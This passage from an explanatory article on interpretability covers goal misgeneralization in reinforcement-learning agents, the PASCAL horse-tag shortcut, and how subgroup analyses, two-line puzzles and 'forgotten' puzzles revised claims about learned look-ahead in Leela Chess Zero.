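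Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and the agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the area where it could appear was quite large. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent that had learned with the cheese at the top right. With no cheese in the maze, it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. In a maze where a step left led closer to the goal, it went left with a probability of 96%, so it had not just learned to move up. Even in the top-right corner, it gave the move towards the cheese a probability below 10%. Each figure comes from a single maze.

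Training data can also fail to distinguish between two visual features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Following either colour or shape would have worked in training, so something in the network or the training method must have favoured colour. The Heist agent's preference for the blue key may instead come from an order that its training levels imposed.

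An agent can fail on a changed level because it pursues the wrong goal or because it can't cope with the change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore extends these tests by measuring how well agents achieve the suspected substitute goal. In one game with at most three reachable chests, an agent carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much priority on collecting them.

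That check would also help with a case in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), where an agent's decisions form a tree that people can read. The goal and the lava were always in the same places during training, and the tree showed that the agent relied on this. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. This confirms that it relied on the layout, but doesn't prove that it was still seeking the goal's old location. An agent trained on randomised layouts solved the new levels.

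Brown and Young tested agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They want to predict the goal an agent will pursue from its training procedure. Such predictions would help researchers decide what to vary in the analysis sample.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Image collections can have the same problem. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants in the PASCAL competition noticed the tags for many years.

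One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image. The other was a deep neural network trained first on other pictures and then on PASCAL. Both did well on the test pictures. But maps of the most important pixels highlighted the tag for the Fisher vector classifier, and the horse and rider for the deep network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed only the tag. When they cut it out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident that the pictures showed horses, while the deep network's decision hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's classification changed from "car" to "horse". Adding a horse picture's tag to a car picture separates two things that went together in training, much like putting a coin in the middle of a level.

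These swaps are strong evidence that the tag can decide the classifier's answer, but they come from selected pictures and don't show how often it does. The paper describes the classifier as relying mainly on the tag, although about four fifths of the horse pictures had none. When the researchers grouped the importance maps by similarity, they found four patterns. Two centred on tags, one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding.

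*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later found that 95% of its sampled importance maps marked the tag as contributing strongly to "horse". The Ferrari is better evidence than these maps, because importance maps can overrate conspicuous watermarks, as Clark and colleagues showed with cats and dogs.

The deep network also shows that skewed training data don't always produce the expected bias. It was trained on the same tagged horse pictures but didn't rely on the tag. It did learn a different shortcut, using the artificial padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed substantially when the researchers changed the padding.

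### A chess network with shuffled pieces

Chess960 is a chess variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used it to study a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at closer to amateur level. They trained probes to recognise six strategic concepts from the network's activations. The table shows results for four of these concepts with their most accurate type of probe.

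| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |

Accuracy fell between the first two conditions in all 18 comparisons (three types of probe for each of six concepts). The drops averaged 7.6 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 11.7. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts.

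The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the probe has its own training sample. The network may represent knight outposts poorly in unfamiliar positions, or it may represent them well while the probe learned to recognise something else that accompanies outposts in standard chess.

Training a new probe on Chess960 should help to distinguish these explanations, since retraining could correct an error in the probe but not one in the network. Retraining did not consistently restore accuracy, but there were only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, and a probe trained on so few may be inaccurate even if the network represents the concept clearly. Training the standard-chess probes on equally few positions would show how much of the shortfall comes from sample size. Probes also can't show whether the network uses the concepts to choose moves.

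### Which reference distribution is right?

The right reference distribution depends on the question.

- The training data suit questions about how the network achieves the performance it learned. They can't separate features that always occurred together.
- The inputs the network will meet in deployment suit questions about what will usually drive its behaviour in use. Researchers may not know these inputs in advance, and they can change.
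- A balanced design, in which the suspected features vary independently and appear equally often, suits questions about which feature the network gives more weight. It doesn't show how often that preference matters, and some of its inputs may never occur in practice.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that ablating a horse classifier's tag feature lowers the "horse" score by 3 on every picture with a tag, and ablating its horse-shape feature lowers the score by 1 on every horse picture.

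| Reference distribution | Horse pictures with a tag | Average effect of the tag feature | Average effect of the shape feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Deployment | 1% | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Balanced design | 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The tag dominates only in the balanced design, even though the network is the same in every row.

The shortcut can still do harm in deployment, even though the tag feature's effect there is tiny. Ablating the feature does nothing when there is no tag, but the classifier may still miss untagged horses because it learned too little about their shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect their Fisher vector classifier to have this problem outside PASCAL. Measuring accuracy on untagged horses would reveal it. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving right doesn't hurt the agent's performance as long as every coin is at the end of its level.

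If researchers don't know the deployment distribution, they can publish the effects for tagged and untagged pictures separately, so that others can weight them once they know how common tags are.

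## How did such checks change the account of look-ahead in a chess network?

Strong chess players choose a move partly by working out what could follow it. Jenner and colleagues asked whether a neural network can learn to do this or only recognises promising patterns on the board. They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines it with a search through possible continuations. Without the search, the network outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass, and still plays far better than most amateurs. They defined look-ahead as the network representing specific future moves, with these representations affecting the move it plays now.

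A 2024 study found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network and identified one attention head as unusually important for it. Two later studies tested the same network on different groups of puzzles, and each changed part of the account.

### Puzzles with one clear answer

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

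- A much smaller version of Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's best reply at least 50%.

The two later studies, which built on the same code, report stricter limits of 5% and 70% for the small network. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

The first condition removes positions that simple pattern recognition can probably solve. The second requires Leela to solve the puzzle, because the researchers' methods look for traces of a particular future line. If Leela fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and the researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. The third ensures that the opponent has one obvious reply, because otherwise the player's follow-up would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

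For activation patching, each puzzle also needed an altered board. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving one piece. They kept those that reduced the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's. From these, they used the one that changed the small network's output least. Patching from such a board targets whatever the full network uses and the small one lacks. That could be look-ahead or better pattern recognition, so the important evidence is where in the network the effects occur.

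Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of a move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. This comparison left out the altered square and the first move's landing square, which the researchers expected to matter anyway.

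The researchers then patched each of the network's 360 attention heads. Head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, and each entry controls how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. It also lowered the log odds much more than setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together.

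Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results support the claim that in some difficult positions, Leela's choice depends on a move two turns later. Jenner and colleagues explicitly don't claim that this happens in every position. The 92% is also specific to the filtered puzzles. If the opponent had several good replies, there might be no single third move to predict. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles showed no effect even in the filtered sample. The researchers looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, but he acknowledged that this might not convince readers.

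### Which puzzles depend on L12H12?

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. They usually do so because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Sacrifices may be hard for the small network, so a filter for difficulty would favour them.

Jenner and colleagues noticed the skew and reported separate results for puzzles where the two squares were the same and where they differed. When the squares differed, most effects were weaker but followed the same pattern. The exception was L12H12, where zeroing the entry between the third and first moves did less damage on these puzzles than zeroing all the other entries.

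The head's average effect therefore depends on how many sacrifices are in the sample. If the head mattered only when the first two moves shared a square, reducing the share of such puzzles from 83% to 47% would lower its average effect by 43%. This assumes the head matters as much in the easier puzzles the filter removed, which may not be true.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) divided the puzzles more finely by giving each one a code with one digit per move. The first landing square is 1, and each new landing square gets the next number. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it there, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. The landing squares are g6, g6 and h4, so the code is 112. The table shows the results of patching attention heads in three-move puzzles.

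| Group | Where the moves land | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, and the third move lands elsewhere | L12H12, with a fall of 0.73 in log odds |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move lands on the square of the opponent's reply | None stands out |
| 123 | Three different squares | None stands out |

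A fall of 0.73 would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. L12H12 had a smaller effect in the other three groups, so its lead over all other heads came largely from one kind of puzzle, which the filter had made more common.

This narrows the role of the head, but evidence for look-ahead remains elsewhere. Patching the third move's landing square had a strong effect in group 112, a moderate one in 123 and a weak one in 122. Information about the third move therefore seems to matter in group 123 even though no single head stands out there, perhaps because several heads contribute.

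Cruz also separated puzzles that end in checkmate from those that don't. Within group 112, zeroing L12H12's entry between the third and first moves did more damage in the checkmate puzzles. In five-move puzzles, another head in the same layer, L12H17, carried similar information and mattered more in the puzzles without checkmate. The two kinds of puzzle may differ in other ways, such as how many moves are forced, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkmate.

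The longer puzzles suggest that L12H12 responds to a pattern of moves rather than to the third move itself. In group 11223, the opponent twice replies on the square the player has just moved to, and the player's fifth move lands on a new square. In these puzzles, the head carried information mainly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. Cruz proposes that the head responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the line, most strongly when the opponent replies on the player's square and the player then moves to a new one. But he developed this rule on the same puzzles, and some groups, such as 12334, don't fit it.

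Cruz also tested longer look-ahead on a separate set of about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. A probe could predict the seventh move's landing square only slightly better than a probe on a random network, and patching that square had a small effect. He concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

### Can two lines matter at once?

The original puzzles each had one winning line, and Leela gave the first move of that line a probability of at least 50%, so they were poorly suited to showing whether the network also follows up a second promising move. Jenner and colleagues listed this as a limitation and distinguished look-ahead along one line from search, which compares several lines.

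Cruz therefore built a set of puzzles with two lines, A and B. Leela had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30%, and each of the next two moves at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the correct solution. He excluded checkmates because the network seemed to treat them differently. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares so that he could tell their effects apart. The altered boards had to meet the patching criteria for both lines. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified.

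Leela may follow two lines much more often than that tiny fraction suggests. Most of the conditions make the experiment easier to interpret, and a position can fail them and still have two promising continuations.

Cruz then patched the squares of one line and measured the odds of the other. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too.

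The result for the first moves follows almost automatically from how Leela calculates move probabilities. Leela computes a move's logit from the final activations of its starting and landing squares, so disrupting the landing square of B's first move tends to lower that move's logit. The softmax then shifts the lost probability to other moves. If A and B each start at 50%, lowering B's logit by 1 raises A to 73%, even if A's logit stays the same.

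The third-move result is more informative because the logit of B's first move doesn't directly depend on where B's third move lands. If disrupting that square makes Leela favour A, information about B's follow-up was probably supporting B's first move. This is evidence that the follow-ups of two different moves can both affect the choice in the same position.

It is weaker evidence that the network deliberately compares lines. The network could evaluate each line separately, with the choice between them made only at the softmax. L12H12 behaved in a way that fits this, since it appeared to move information within each line but little between lines. The head did connect the lines in a few puzzles that Cruz built by hand, with two routes to checkmate, but such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training.

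Cruz's patching results also come from small groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela's probabilities for the two first moves still differed noticeably, which may have weakened the effects.

Jenner described a similar but informal test on the AXRP podcast. His team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves would start a winning attack. When they disrupted one move, the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they disrupted both, it fell by more than the sum of the separate effects. One would expect this pattern if either line alone were enough for a high estimate. The team never ran the test on a large set of puzzles or published it.

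### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

The requirement that Leela solve every puzzle mattered more. In a solved puzzle, the network plays the move that look-ahead supports. A sample of only solved puzzles can therefore show that look-ahead contributes to the right answer, but not how often look-ahead supports the right move while the network plays a different one.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for those cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they have since revised. They used the logit lens, which passes each layer's activations straight to the network's output stage, skipping the later layers. This roughly shows which move the network ranks highest at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They called these forgotten puzzles.

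This also offers a way around Jenner and colleagues' practical problem. If the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer, it is reasonable to look for the correct line even though Leela plays a different move.

Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filters as the original study, except that the puzzles had to be forgotten rather than solved. Leela still had to give the player's later moves at least 50% probability after the correct first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so 27% of the combined set was forgotten. This percentage doesn't measure how often Leela errs in ordinary play, because the puzzles are unusually hard and the set excludes those that no layer solved.

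An intermediate layer could also rank the correct move first for a poor reason. For example, the researchers note that early layers favour greedy captures and that 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. They therefore repeated the original tests for look-ahead.

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's landing square | An unusually large effect in 85.9% of puzzles | About 5% expected if it were an ordinary square |
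| Zeroing L12H12's entry between the third and first moves | More damage than zeroing all its other entries in 61.6% of puzzles | 50% if each were equally likely to do more |
| Predicting the third move with a probe | Up to 79% accuracy | 90% on solved puzzles |

The probe's lower accuracy on forgotten puzzles may reflect the puzzles as well as the network's look-ahead, because probes on a random network also did worse on these puzzles.

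These tests show that information about the correct line is usually present and affects the correct move's probability. They don't show that look-ahead put the correct move first. To test whether it did, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries did so in 9.8%. When they also zeroed the corresponding entry in another head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that zeroed one other entry in each head.

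Look-ahead was therefore necessary for some of the intermediate solutions. In more than half of these puzzles, though, the correct move still ranked first after both cuts. Sandmann and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. But pattern recognition may have been enough in some of the puzzles where the correct move still ranked first.

### What overrides the solution?

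The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the correct move gives check in 76.9%. In 68.3% of cases, Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention stage, so the change happened in the final feed-forward stage, where the network processes each square separately.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured this with the formulas for king safety and threats in Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent's king or created threats, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

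They then estimated which direction in the activations increased each preference and steered the network the other way. The most effective change, made in the second-to-last layer, weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the steering direction using positions from ordinary games and its strength using a different set of puzzles, so they had not tuned the method to this sample.

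On that other set of 10,000 general puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with steering but failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that steering only uncovers solutions the network had already found, because steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive in a sample where aggressive moves are usually right.

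For the same reason, we can't infer from the 71.7% whether steering would improve Leela's play in ordinary games. The later layers usually improve play. In a tournament between versions that took their moves from different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version one layer earlier was rated 1670. A preference for safety may be sensible in most games but still cause errors when a sacrifice wins.

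The researchers also checked whether the network was doing what its training rewarded. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of the engine's search, so they ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The researchers think the network was probably never trained on them and carried over a preference that works well in other positions.

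They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they tested the causes in only one.

### How the account changed

| Check | Account before | Account after |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping puzzles by where the moves land | L12H12 is the most important head for look-ahead. | L12H12 leads when the opponent replies on the first move's square, and matters most before a checkmate. Other heads matter in other groups. |
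| Choosing puzzles with two promising lines | The follow-up to the winning move affects the choice. | The follow-ups to two different moves can both affect the choice, though a direct comparison between them remains unproven. |
| Including puzzles that Leela gets wrong | Look-ahead supports the move that Leela plays. | Look-ahead can support one move while Leela plays another. |

The original evidence that a future move's landing square matters has held up in both solved and forgotten puzzles. It is still uncertain how much look-ahead matters in positions that nobody selected for it. Jenner told AXRP his best guess was that look-ahead is always active but doesn't always influence the output, because simpler patterns are sometimes enough to find the right move. In the forgotten puzzles, by contrast, look-ahead supports the right move but a simpler preference leads the network away from it.
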